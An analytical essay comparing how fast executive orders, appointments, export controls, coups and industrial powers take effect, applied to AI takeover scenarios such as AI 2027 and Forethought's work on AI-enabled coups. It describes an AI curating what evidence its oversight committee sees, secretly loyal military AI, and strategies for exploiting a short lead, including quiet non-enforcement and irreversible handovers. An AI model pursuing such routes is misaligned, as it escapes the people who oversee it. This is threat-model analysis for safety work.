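An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. The president can sign one at any time, and it takes effect immediately unless it sets a later date. It can direct how officials use the powers and money Congress has given them, but it can't override a statute or the Constitution. President Trump signed 292 orders between 20 January 2025 and 22 October 2026, about half of them in his first 100 days, according to States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* (2026). Preparing an order takes longer than signing it. Kiowa County Press' *Trump's executive orders can make change* describes how agencies first bargain over the content, which would be harder to speed up with AI than the drafting.

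Opponents don't challenge most of Trump's executive orders in court. States United, an advocacy group that supports states' challenges to the orders, found that at least 34 of the 292, about 12%, had faced a challenge in federal court. But opponents fight the important ones hard. Above the Law's *Rule by Lawsuit* (2025) analysed 327 district court cases against executive orders from just over the first half of 2025.

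The challenged orders have had different outcomes. On 20 January 2025, Trump signed an order to end automatic citizenship for some children born in the United States. A judge blocked it three days later, and it never took effect. In June 2026 the Supreme Court found it unconstitutional.

An unlawful presidential order can stay in force for about a year if judges let it continue during an appeal, and the president can replace it when they stop it. President Trump signed the first of a series of tariff orders in February 2025, and the US Court of International Trade ruled against them that May. The government kept collecting the tariffs while it appealed, until the Supreme Court rejected their legal basis in February 2026. Trump then imposed a new tariff under another law. The trade court struck that down in May 2026, and he turned to a third law. 25 states have challenged his use of it.

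An order that is needed by a certain date can fail without a final court judgment, as Trump's order on postal voting did for the 2026 election. He signed it on 31 March, and the Postal Service's new rule for mail ballots took effect on 21 August, 143 days later. A federal court blocked the rule's mandatory parts, and on 14 September the Supreme Court declined to lift that block. The November election took place without the new requirements, although the courts have still not settled whether the order is lawful.

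The Supreme Court has sided with the administration more often than these cases suggest. By June 2026 Lawfare's *Trump Administration Litigation Tracker*, which covers actions related to national security, listed 371 active cases, 19 Supreme Court decisions that suspended or cancelled lower-court orders, and two that upheld an order against the administration. The government chooses which defeats to take to the Supreme Court, so it may pick those it expects the Court to overturn.

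Presidents can also make it harder for others to check their decisions. In November Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. This would apply to AI companies with government contracts.

### Orders that officials don't carry out

Even an order that no court blocks may change little. LSE's *Executive orders are not always effective* (2014) describes research by the political scientist Joshua Kennedy, who looked for final regulations that cited an executive order as part of their authority. Between 1989 and 2011, any single order had slightly under a 2.5% chance of producing one. This is a poor measure of disobedience, because many orders need no new regulation. In *‘Do This! Do That!’ and Nothing Will Happen*, Kennedy (2014) concluded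 more cautiously that agencies do not carry out every directive and that presidents have to bargain with them. Nobody has a good overall rate of compliance, partly because agencies' work is hard to observe systematically, as Kennedy and Rudalevige acknowledge in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* (2025).

Agencies did much better with President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, checked the 21 requirements due within 90 days and could verify that agencies had finished 11 and were working on eight. Government Executive (2024) reported that federal auditors checked 13 management and staffing requirements due by the end of March 2024 and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them.

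Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that only 12% of agencies had published the plans that an earlier AI order required. Under a later budget-office memo with similar aims, 86% of the agencies examined submitted a compliance plan or a written statement about their use of AI. The way the White House writes and follows up an order probably explains some of the difference. Biden's AI order had clearer tasks and deadlines than its predecessors, and outsiders were watching how agencies carried it out. AI could help the White House draft precise instructions and track thousands of tasks.

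President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. New presidents often revoke their predecessors' orders. In 1993, 2001 and 2009, new presidents reversed a rule on what federal contractors must tell their workers about unions, each time within weeks of taking office (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*). Thrower (2017) criticises earlier research for largely ignoring how easily later administrations can change an order (*To Revoke or Not Revoke?*).

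About three quarters of executive orders since 1937 have never been revoked. Revocation is an imperfect measure of durability, because a single order by President Reagan in 1986 accounts for almost a quarter of revocations, and most of the orders it revoked had already served their purpose.

An order's effects can also last after it is cancelled. A later president can end a policy of selling public land or publishing secret files, but can't easily recover land already sold or make published files secret again. The same would be true of advanced chips that had reached another country, or a powerful AI model that anyone could already download. Someone with a short lead should therefore prefer decisions that hand something over, rather than decisions that officials must keep enforcing.

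### Appointments and dismissals

A persuader who gets an ally appointed gains influence that lasts beyond one conversation. A US president can dismiss a cabinet member within a day. A permanent replacement needs the Senate's approval, which often takes months, but an acting official can usually serve for 210 days in the meantime. Advisers who hold no formal office don't need Senate approval.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel to recommend how the United States should keep its military advantage. Its leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. The full panel first met the next day. Three watchdog groups sued on 2 November, arguing that the panel had broken the law on open meetings and balanced membership. On 23 November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records and called its activities "entirely opaque",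 as IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reported. The panel could keep working, and by then its members had had access to the Pentagon for almost eight weeks. The panel can only make recommendations, which Hegseth can ignore.

Dismissing an official can backfire, because the next one may be no more helpful. President Trump dismissed James Comey, the head of the FBI, on 9 May 2017. Eight days later the Justice Department appointed a special counsel to take over the investigation Comey had been leading, and it continued for almost two more years.

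### Guidance and decisions not to act

An agency can also change policy by announcing how it will interpret or enforce an existing law. US agencies can usually issue such guidance without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May. Two days earlier, without going through Congress, the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the rule and warned companies that using certain advanced chips from China's Huawei could break American export law.

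The next head of an agency can withdraw its guidance just as fast, and courts can reject its reading of the law. Courts are less likely to overturn a decision not to enforce a law, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that they should normally not review such decisions. An AI company that wanted to avoid enforcement might therefore need to persuade only one official. A rival would have little chance of overturning the decision in court, and the public might never learn of it.

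### Decisions by and between other governments

Other governments have similar powers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law, which no minister had used before, to take power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker that makes simple but essential chips for cars. The Dutch government had already fallen and was serving only as a caretaker, but the order let him block or reverse the company's decisions for up to a year. Within days China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers warned that they would run short of parts. This pressure led the minister to suspend the order on 19 November, after 50 days, without a court or parliament having to intervene.

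Leaders can also make informal agreements, which need no ratification. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later. Each leader could order his own forces to carry out these steps, and the United States had finished its withdrawal by the middle of 1992. The two sides did not arrange inspections, so neither could be sure that the other had kept its word.

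Agreements that require several countries to change their own rules take longer. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China on 7 October 2022, and officials from the Netherlands and Japan agreed to similar restrictions in late January 2023. Japan's controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September, almost 11 months after the American ones. China kept buying machines in the meantime. If someone had a twelve-month lead, an agreement that took this long would take effect just before the lead ended.

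### Decisions by company heads

The head of an AI company can change its products without advance approval from any government or anyone else. Anthropic withdrew two models on the evening it received the letter. But such a decision lasts only while the head has the support of the board, the staff and the government.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the board had gone. An AI that persuaded a board or a chief executive to do something drastic could meet the same resistance.

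### Uses for the holder of an AI lead

Whoever holds a lead would want to slow rivals, speed up their own construction and avoid restrictions. Controls on chips and chipmaking machines are probably the best way to slow a rival abroad, because they restrict what the rival can build. Supplier bans and limits on model access are better suited to domestic rivals. The two bans of 2026 were short or narrow, though, and Anthropic seems to have remained among the leading developers despite them.

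Presidents and ministers can also speed up federal permits. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to approve data centres and their power supplies faster. The energy secretary can keep an old power station running by emergency order, as he did in May 2025 with a Michigan coal plant eight days before it was due to close. Each order lasts up to 90 days, but he has renewed the Michigan one more than once. These measures don't remove the need for state permits, which Texas froze for about eight weeks, or speed up the delivery of transformers.

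Persuading officials to do nothing may be the most useful option. It takes one conversation at the right time, leaves no document for a court to examine, and preserves an existing lead. But rivals can talk to the same officials, and a decision that depends on one person is both the easiest kind to win and the easiest for someone else to reverse a week later.

| Time to take effect | Instrument | Who decides | Observed time | Who can undo it | Durability |
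|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Change to an AI product | Company head | Hours (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | Company head, board, government | Low, unless users can already download the model |
| Days | Export control by letter | Commerce Department | Same day | The department, president, courts | Low: 18 days for Fable 5, about 3 months for the H20 chip |
| Days | Enforcement guidance | Head of an agency | Same day | Next head of the agency, president, sometimes courts | Low for guidance, higher for a decision not to act |
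| Days | Executive order under existing powers | President | On signature | Courts, Congress, next president | Varies: some never take effect, most are never revoked |
| Days | Advisory appointment | Minister or president | 1 day (Project Meridian) | The same person, sometimes courts | Low to medium |
| Days to start, months to complete | Supplier ban | Defence secretary | 4 days to declare, 180 days allowed for removal | Courts, next secretary | Medium: more than 8 months so far for Anthropic |
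| Weeks | Informal agreement between two leaders | Heads of government | 8 days (1991) | Either leader | Low, except for steps already taken |
| Months | Executive order that needs a new regulation | President, then an agency | 143 days (mail ballots) | Courts, next president | Medium |
| Months | Joint export controls | Several governments | Almost 11 months (chipmaking machines) | Any of the governments | Medium to high |
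| Months | Purchase of a major software system | Ministry | Usually months | The ministry, at a cost | High: about 10 years for Palantir in France |

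## From influence over leaders to control of factories and forces

One premise of the case for persuasion is that the people an AI could persuade already command factories and armed forces, so whoever wins them over can skip the physical buildout. For that to work, the leader has to be convinced, give the order and be obeyed. Experiments on persuasion measure only the first step. An official who signs an export-control letter can usually expect others to carry it out, because the order looks lawful and is part of their normal work. The case for persuasion depends on people also obeying orders that are not routine. That is much harder to measure in advance, because a leader who has never given an outrageous order doesn't know who would refuse one.

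### Martial law in South Korea

Nobody had to persuade President Yoon Suk Yeol to declare martial law on 3 December 2024. He seems to have been preparing for weeks. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reported that an appeals court gave him 23 years in prison for drone flights into North Korea meant to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law. His lawyers say the flights were a response to North Korean balloons carrying rubbish.

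Yoon also gave the order quickly. He called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly beforehand, but several testified that he told them his decision instead of asking for their views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). He announced martial law on television at 10:29 pm.

The National Assembly can end martial law by a vote, so Yoon had to stop its members from meeting. The Constitutional Court found that he had sent soldiers to the Assembly and ordered them to break down the doors and drag people out before enough members had gathered, according to the translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). He also phoned the national police chief six times, and police blocked the entrances. Yoon denied ordering anyone to drag lawmakers out (JURIST, *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers*, 2025).

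| Time since the announcement | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 minutes | A colonel first refuses to let military helicopters into Seoul's airspace |
| 71 minutes | The helicopters reach the Assembly |
| 2 hours 33 minutes | Lawmakers vote 190 to 0 to end martial law |
| About 6 hours | The government lifts martial law |
| 11 days | The Assembly impeaches Yoon |
| 122 days | The Constitutional Court removes him |
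| 182 days | Voters elect his rival, Lee Jae-myung |

Few people openly rebelled that night, but many did less than Yoon wanted. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused the helicopters three times because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. This delayed them by 40 minutes. Another colonel, ordered to remove lawmakers, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. The deputy head of the intelligence service ignored Yoon's order, given by phone, to help with arrests.

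The 40-minute delay may have decided the outcome. Lawmakers began heading for the Assembly at about 11:15 pm, and more than 150 had arrived by around midnight, enough to hold a vote, according to *A timeline of anger, bravery and defiance* (2024). Without the delay, the helicopters would have landed at about 11 pm, before most lawmakers had set out.

Some officers obeyed one order but refused another. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, sent his troops to parliament but said he had defied an order to drag lawmakers out (Bloomberg, *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers*, 2024). The police chief sent officers to block the building but would not help arrest politicians. Soldiers also entered the election commission's offices and took the phones of staff on duty, although seven military lawyers had objected to a search there. The Constitutional Court concluded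 that the Assembly was able to vote only because of public resistance and the "passive execution of duties" by soldiers and police.

A month later, in January 2025, Yoon's presidential guards were still loyal enough to resist investigators who came to arrest him, although the Assembly had already impeached him. Obedience therefore depended on who received an order and what they were told to do. A better-prepared president might have succeeded. The court that convicted Yoon of insurrection found that his plan was not very sophisticated and that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*.

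Anyone whose influence depended on Yoon would have lost most of it within 11 days, when impeachment suspended him from office. He is appealing his life sentence for the insurrection, and UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* gives 26 January 2027 as the ruling date. The trial court also sentenced the former defence minister to 30 years and the police chief to 12, so South Korean officials now have a stronger reason to refuse orders like these.

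### Coups as a coordination problem

Officers who receive such an order have to guess what other officers will do. In *Seizing Power*, Singh (2017) argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each player does best by making the same choice as the others. He bases this on interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. An officer who dislikes the government may still defend it if he expects his colleagues to do so, because he could be killed if he ends up on the losing side.

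Suppose 20 officers would all support a coup if they expected at least half of the others to join, but each thinks only five of the others would. Nobody acts, even though all 20 are willing. An AI that privately persuaded each of them would not change this, because no officer would know that it had persuaded the others. They need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh takes much of this argument from the political scientist Michael Chwe.

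Yoon's secrecy made coordination harder. Kwak told his troops nothing about martial law before 10:30 pm, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *Ex-Commander Kwak refutes Yoon's 'warning martial law' claim*. The secrecy lowered the risk of a leak, but it also gave few officers reason to expect that others would go along. The 190–0 vote then publicly signaled to all of them that martial law had lost its legal basis, and security forces began to leave within minutes.

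About half of the coup attempts in Singh's data succeeded. Attempts led by top officers succeed much more often than those led by lower ranks, so being able to persuade a general should help. But high rank doesn't guarantee success. The August 1991 coup attempt in the Soviet Union collapsed in three days, even though the plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB.

The success rate says little about the chances of a coup begun at an arbitrary time, because plotters choose when to act. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, argues that they move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so the observed rate mainly reflects how they weigh risk against reward. If success is worth V to them and failure costs C, they should act once the chance of success, p, satisfies

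p ≥ C / (V + C)

The threshold is 50% when V and C are equal, and 75% when failure is three times as bad as success is good. Plotters who can wait years for good odds may therefore succeed about half the time. Someone who has to act before a twelve-month lead runs out can't be as selective and should expect to succeed less often.

### Legal powers over industry

Leaders usually don't need soldiers to get more from factories. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts that serve national defence, which the act defines broadly, and fill them before other orders. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 priority orders a year, so companies are used to complying. A president persuaded by an AI could start using these powers almost at once.

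A priority order mainly shortens the wait behind other customers. Suppose a factory finishes ten large transformers a month, each takes four months to build, and 240 customers are waiting for one each. A new customer would wait about 28 months, but one with priority would wait only about four. If the president wanted 240 transformers, though, the last would still take about 28 months, because the factory would be no faster. Priority therefore helps someone who needs a few scarce machines much more than someone who wants to equip a whole new industry.

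The law also has limits that reflect what factories can do. A company can normally reject an order for something it doesn't supply. If it can't meet the delivery date, it has to offer the earliest date it can manage. The act doesn't let the president force anyone to take a job. Other parts of the act provide loans and purchase guarantees for new production lines, but those lines still have to be built. Congress has to renew most of these powers every few years.

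On 27 March 2020 President Trump ordered officials to use the act to make General Motors produce ventilators for COVID patients. The company was already preparing to make an existing design at a plant in Indiana. It signed a federal contract on 8 April and delivered 30,000 ventilators by about the start of September. That is very fast for a carmaker entering a new business, but the order explains little of that speed because the work had begun before it.

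A president who seizes factories unlawfully may not keep them for long. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. He returned the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

The premise that winning over leaders also brings control of factories therefore holds for existing factories and the goods they already make. It is weaker for new products, because fully refitting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Even far greater political control doesn't remove the wait. Stalin could order almost anyone to do almost anything and had stolen American designs, but the first Soviet atomic test still came four years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

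### Automated forces and officials

Advanced AI might remove the need for human obedience. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems that obeyed one person replaced them, that check would disappear. For example, a president in Yoon's position would not have to worry about a colonel questioning the purpose of a flight.

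Forethought describes several ways such systems could come to obey the wrong person. A head of state might use his lawful position as commander-in-chief to insist that military AI follow his orders. The head of an AI company might secretly make its systems loyal to himself, and they could pass that loyalty on to the models they help build. An attacker much better at hacking than anyone else might seize control of systems the army already used. Someone might also build a new force in secret.

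All of these routes except the secret force require the state to have already deployed autonomous military systems, and the secret force must itself be physically built. Suppose an AI needs three months to win over a president, and the army needs 30 months to buy and deploy enough autonomous systems. If the army starts only after the president is convinced, the route takes 33 months. If the army has already started for other reasons, persuasion adds no time, but the route still can't finish before the systems arrive. In both cases, a twelve-month lead that begins before deployment is too short.

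Seizing power could require building much less than an entire army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. An army might deploy thousands of drones years before factories could produce millions of humanoid robots. A lead would be far more dangerous than the same lead today if it came after rivalry between states had pushed them to automate their forces, because much of the physical work would already be done.

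Replacing officials is quicker, because AI that drafts decisions, processes claims or monitors citizens runs on existing computers. Forethought warns that even without an automated army, loyal AI in government could strengthen surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents. That could let a leader gradually escape legal limits. But like Yoon, such a leader would still need armed people to obey orders in a confrontation.

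Automated forces also don't have to obey blindly. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, require it to follow the law and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. An army built this way might resist an illegal order more reliably than frightened conscripts would. It is harder to decide what the systems should do when authorities disagree. In Seoul, soldiers had orders from their president, and then parliament voted the other way. Most chose restraint, partly because the orders seemed wrong to them. Forethought doubts that military leaders will want machines to make such judgments, and thinks a crisis could lead them to deploy systems without adequate safeguards.

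### Ruling while people still run the economy

Anyone who takes over a government still needs millions of people to keep the economy running. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The elected government fled and called a general strike, many civil servants refused to work for Kapp, and he gave up after four days. His troops controlled the capital, but they couldn't run the ministries, power stations or railways. If AI could do all that work, a general strike would lose most of its force.

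A commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what an AI would do with power while it still needed people, and how this would differ from a company's chief executive choosing a set of values and convincing people to live by them. There may be little difference while people are still needed, because both the AI and the executive would have to keep workers, officials and soldiers willing to cooperate, and could lose power if they failed.

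The plan suggested in reply was to speed up the deployment of robots before taking over. Political influence could help a good deal with this, since a friendly government can provide land, permits, money and priority orders.

Such a plan would happen largely in public, so opponents would have time to respond, but they might not recognise it. The person who replied pointed out that events would probably look much the same if researchers really had solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, except that no takeover would follow. Governments and companies would have ordinary economic reasons to build the robots in either case, so opponents could not infer the AI's aims from the buildout alone.

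## How takeover scenarios time the gain of political influence

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, also follows the plan of winning over officials, speeding up robot production and then taking over. It gives a date for each step, which shows how much time it allows for politics and how much for factories.

### AI 2027

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company two or three months ahead of its Chinese rival. AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, the best AI researchers in August and the best humans at every kind of mental work in December. In October, the public learns from a leaked memo that OpenBrain's newest system may be working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders call for a pause, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain.

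The scenario has two endings, and in the "race" ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system. A chapter called "Superhuman Politicking" covers the next month. A new AI, which serves the old one's aims, has read the company's emails and messages. It can predict which evidence would alarm the committee, and makes sure the committee sees only evidence that reassures it. The committee gives it more autonomy. China's leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because his side is winning.

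In December, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress start talking to the AI directly, most of them for hours a day. Within a few months, most senior officials trust it as an adviser, and by mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept its advice. The AI therefore takes about eight months to go from its first political gain to effective control of the government.

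Building the factories and robots takes longer than gaining influence. The AI persuades the armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, and the government creates special economic zones where it waives regulations and lets AI plan the factories. By the end of 2028 the factories are making a million robots a month. The AI could plausibly have attempted a coup a year earlier, but humans might still have been able to switch it off. It kills almost everyone in mid-2030, about two years after it gained control of the government. In this story, the AI first gains influence through persuasion, but doesn't move against humans until the robots exist.

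The scenario's figure of a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, looks very high next to measured growth. Denain and Rivière thought 5–10 million humanoids a year would be plausible or ambitious by the end of 2030. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months from its 2025 level of about 16,000, it would reach roughly 500,000 a year by the end of 2027. To reach 12 million a year within another year, it would have to double every 2.6 months, about twice as fast as American synthetic rubber output did in the Second World War. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the scenario's figure includes several kinds of robot and a superintelligence runs the factories.

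Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has doubts about this step too. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, he notes that Ford's Willow Run plant was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it during the Second World War, with almost unlimited money and political support. He is sceptical that a superintelligence could manage a similar conversion in one year.

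### A company head who waits for an election

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published Alex Kastner's scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The scenario keeps AI 2027's dates for AI progress. Its AI serves the head of the leading company, who gains power in three political steps.

- **Late 2027.** The president signs an executive order creating a committee to oversee the company.
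- **Early 2028.** The president uses the Defense Production Act to put the country's computing power for advanced AI into a single project, which the company dominates.
- **November 2028.** An ally of the company head wins the presidential election, and the new president makes him a special adviser.

The committee reduces the company head's visible influence, so his first real gain is the consolidation of computing power. Without it, the company's American rivals could have caught up before the election, because they are only three to six months behind and the vote is still about ten months away.

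Even with a superintelligence helping him, the company head waits for the date set by law. An earlier version of the scenario had a military coup instead. Kastner dropped it because he thought an AI able to overpower the army with robots could probably achieve the same result less crudely. According to a footnote in the scenario, a coup might also cause unnecessary turmoil and resistance. These reasons suggest that persuasion is safer for the person taking power, but they don't show that it is faster.

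Kastner suspects the AI wouldn't need superhuman political skill. It might be enough for it to match the best human politicians, know what everyone wants and influence everyone in a coordinated way. He also stresses that the company head starts with power and prestige. Making an unknown person the favourite to win an election would be a much harder test of persuasion.

### A scenario with stronger rivals

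In a third scenario, Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and the government reacts more competently. In May or June 2027, after an AI error kills four hospital patients, Congress passes a long-debated bill on testing advanced models. In October, within about three weeks of a leak about the aims of OpenBrain's best AI, the president orders the company to shut it down. In November he uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to a rival.

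The AI survives elsewhere and offers its help to political leaders in several dozen countries. More than a dozen governments cautiously start using it that month, and many later put it in charge of weapons. But the AI and its Chinese ally estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, so they settle for a deal. By the end of December the United States and China have signed a treaty that shuts down about 90% of the world's computing power for AI.

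The AI gains influence at least as quickly here as in AI 2027, but never gets sole control. Kokotajlo found the sequence "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He still takes it seriously, because similar things happen quite often in the tabletop exercises his group runs, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies. These exercises can show which moves tempt the players, but they are weaker evidence about speed, because a player can announce a treaty without waiting for a legislature to approve it.

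### Influence that grows over many years

Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes a loss of control with no dated turning point. In his scenario, society increasingly uses AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as raising profits or reducing reported crime. These goals gradually drift from what people really want, while people become less able to change course. Christiano also expects some AI systems to seek influence for its own sake and to gain it by being useful. Leaders might eventually find that they no longer control their own institutions. The final loss of control could still be sudden if a war or other shock made many automated systems fail at once.

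*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose political influence without any AI plotting against them. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in those roles, governments have less reason to listen, and elections can matter less and less even if they continue on schedule. Similar changes in the economy and in culture reinforce the effect.

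Neither work gives a timetable. Both fit the measured pace of institutions better than the dated scenarios do, since a ministry can come to depend on a supplier over ten years without anyone deciding that it should. But the process they describe offers little to someone with a short lead, because nobody is directing it and its benefits may go to whoever leads later.

| Scenario | Superhuman AI | First political gain | Effective political control | Large-scale robot production | Longest step |
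|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | August 2027 in AI research, December in everything | November 2027: more autonomy | By mid-2028 | End of 2028: a million a month | Physical expansion, until mid-2030 |
| Kastner | As in AI 2027 | Early 2028: control of computing power | Some time after January 2029 | Factories by late 2028, no output given | Waiting for the 2028 election |
| Veld | September 2027 in AI research | November 2027: use by foreign governments | Never; a deal in December 2027 | No figure; robots in daily life by 2029 | Making chips to enforce the treaty, nearly a year |
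| Christiano | No date | Gradual | No date | No date | Growing dependence on AI |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | No date | Gradual | Possibly nobody has it | No date | Replacing people in the economy and the state |

The team's newest scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list rather than a prediction, so its dates are weak evidence of how fast anyone could take power.

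In all three dated scenarios, the leading company is between one and about six months ahead of its closest rival. People in the industry seem to expect something similar. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research. The typical answer was about three months, and that the company would give up one of those months to be safer. A show of hands is weak evidence. If the answer is right, the remaining two months would leave time for an executive order or an export-control letter, but for a new law only in an emergency.

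### The political steps compared with real events

The dated scenarios mix steps that governments take all the time with steps that no government has taken.

| Step | Time in the scenario | Closest real events | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee to oversee an AI company | Weeks | Project Meridian's panel met one day after its creation | Ordinary |
| Order to shut down a company's best AI | About three weeks after a leak | In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of a government letter | Ordinary in speed |
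| Testing law after four deaths | Under two months | Patriot Act, 45 days; gun law after Uvalde, 31 days; no federal AI safety law almost five months after the Hugging Face attack | Fast |
| One project controls US computing power for AI | Weeks to a few months | Seizure of the railways in 1917, 2 days; courts reversed the steel seizure of 1952 after 55 days | Fast, and legally doubtful |
| Ally wins the presidency | On the normal election date | Macron and Zelensky took office within six months of announcing | Ordinary |
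| Zones free of most regulation | Within 2028 | The 2026 permitting law passed about three months after its introduction, but after years of debate | Fast |
| Most senior officials rely on one AI | A few months | Kissinger earned Nixon's trust within three years | Without precedent |
| Armed forces adopt AI widely and remove humans from decisions | Within 2028 | Major new US weapons take 11–12 years | Without precedent |
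| US–China treaty that shuts down most AI computing | Under four weeks | Final talks on the 1963 nuclear test ban took ten days, and the treaty took effect 66 days after signature | Without precedent |

The US government's takeover of the railways is the best precedent for consolidating computing power. President Woodrow Wilson announced the takeover on 26 December 1917. The government took control two days later and ran the railways as one system until 1920. But the country was at war, and a 1916 law explicitly allowed the president to take over transport in wartime. The Defense Production Act mainly lets a president make companies fill government orders first. A company that lost its data centres under that act would probably sue, but even a ruling in its favour might come too late if the lead lasted only a few months.

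Special economic zones also have a partial American precedent. Since 2005 the secretary of homeland security has been able to waive any law that would delay building a border barrier. Congress could pass a similar law for robot factories, but its members would first have to agree on it, and the factories would still need power and machinery.

The 1963 treaty is a weaker precedent than its ten days of talks suggest, because the two sides had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. It also required them only to stop testing nuclear bombs in certain places. Veld's treaty shuts down most of an industry and takes effect within weeks, which leaves almost no time for the Senate to approve it.

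Winning the election is the most ordinary of these steps, but its consequences in Kastner's scenario are less ordinary. He compares the company head's new position to Elon Musk's at the start of Donald Trump's second term. Musk left the government after about four months and quarrelled publicly with the president within days of leaving. An ally in office doesn't guarantee lasting control, so a scenario that assumes lasting control needs a reason why the president never turns on his adviser.

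### Institutional delay and counter-moves

Critics of AI 2027 think it overestimates how fast the world changes. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said in January 2026 that the "enormous inertia" of the real world would delay a complete change in society, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before a new technology makes much difference.

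Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of five scenarios ranging from a plateau to an intelligence explosion, also warns that many people underestimate how strongly society might actively resist AI's effects on work and culture. AI 2027 does include a backlash, with subpoenas, angry allies and a hostile public, but in the race ending none of it stops the company. A 6–4 vote decides the outcome, and in the other ending humans shut the system down. Events in 2026 support this warning about resistance, because AI much weaker than that in AI 2027 was enough to provoke a freeze on data centres in Texas, an export control on Anthropic's best models and a training pause at OpenAI.

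AI 2027's main reply is that its story needs very little persuasion. It explicitly doesn't claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. It says the plot would still work if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The committee already believes the AI is probably safe, China is close behind and officials have other things to worry about. Alexander likewise says ruling out superhuman persuasion wouldn't change the scenario much.

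This reply is convincing for "Superhuman Politicking", where the AI needs the government to keep doing what it is already doing. Baumgartner and colleagues' study of lobbying suggests that this is much easier than getting policy changed. The reply is weaker for the later steps, because the special economic zones and the new military systems are changes in policy. A typical lobbyist would probably fail to get both within a year, so these steps need either far better persuasion or a very frightened government.

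In these scenarios, political influence comes quickly largely because of fear. Alexander argues that if China were also close to superintelligence, delaying automation by more than a year or so would be "slow-motion national suicide", so the government would support the factories. He expects the company to raise money easily, and points out that in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined. Fear has sped up wartime production and led to emergency laws within weeks. But a company that buys a carmaker still has to wait for the carmaker's plants to be refitted.

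He also thinks delay would mostly hurt those trying to stop the AI. If progress is this fast, he sees no time for a grassroots campaign or safety legislation, which leaves safety to a few people inside the companies. Events in 2026 partly support his view, since Congress moved far more slowly than officials who used powers they already had.

### How the authors now rate their dates

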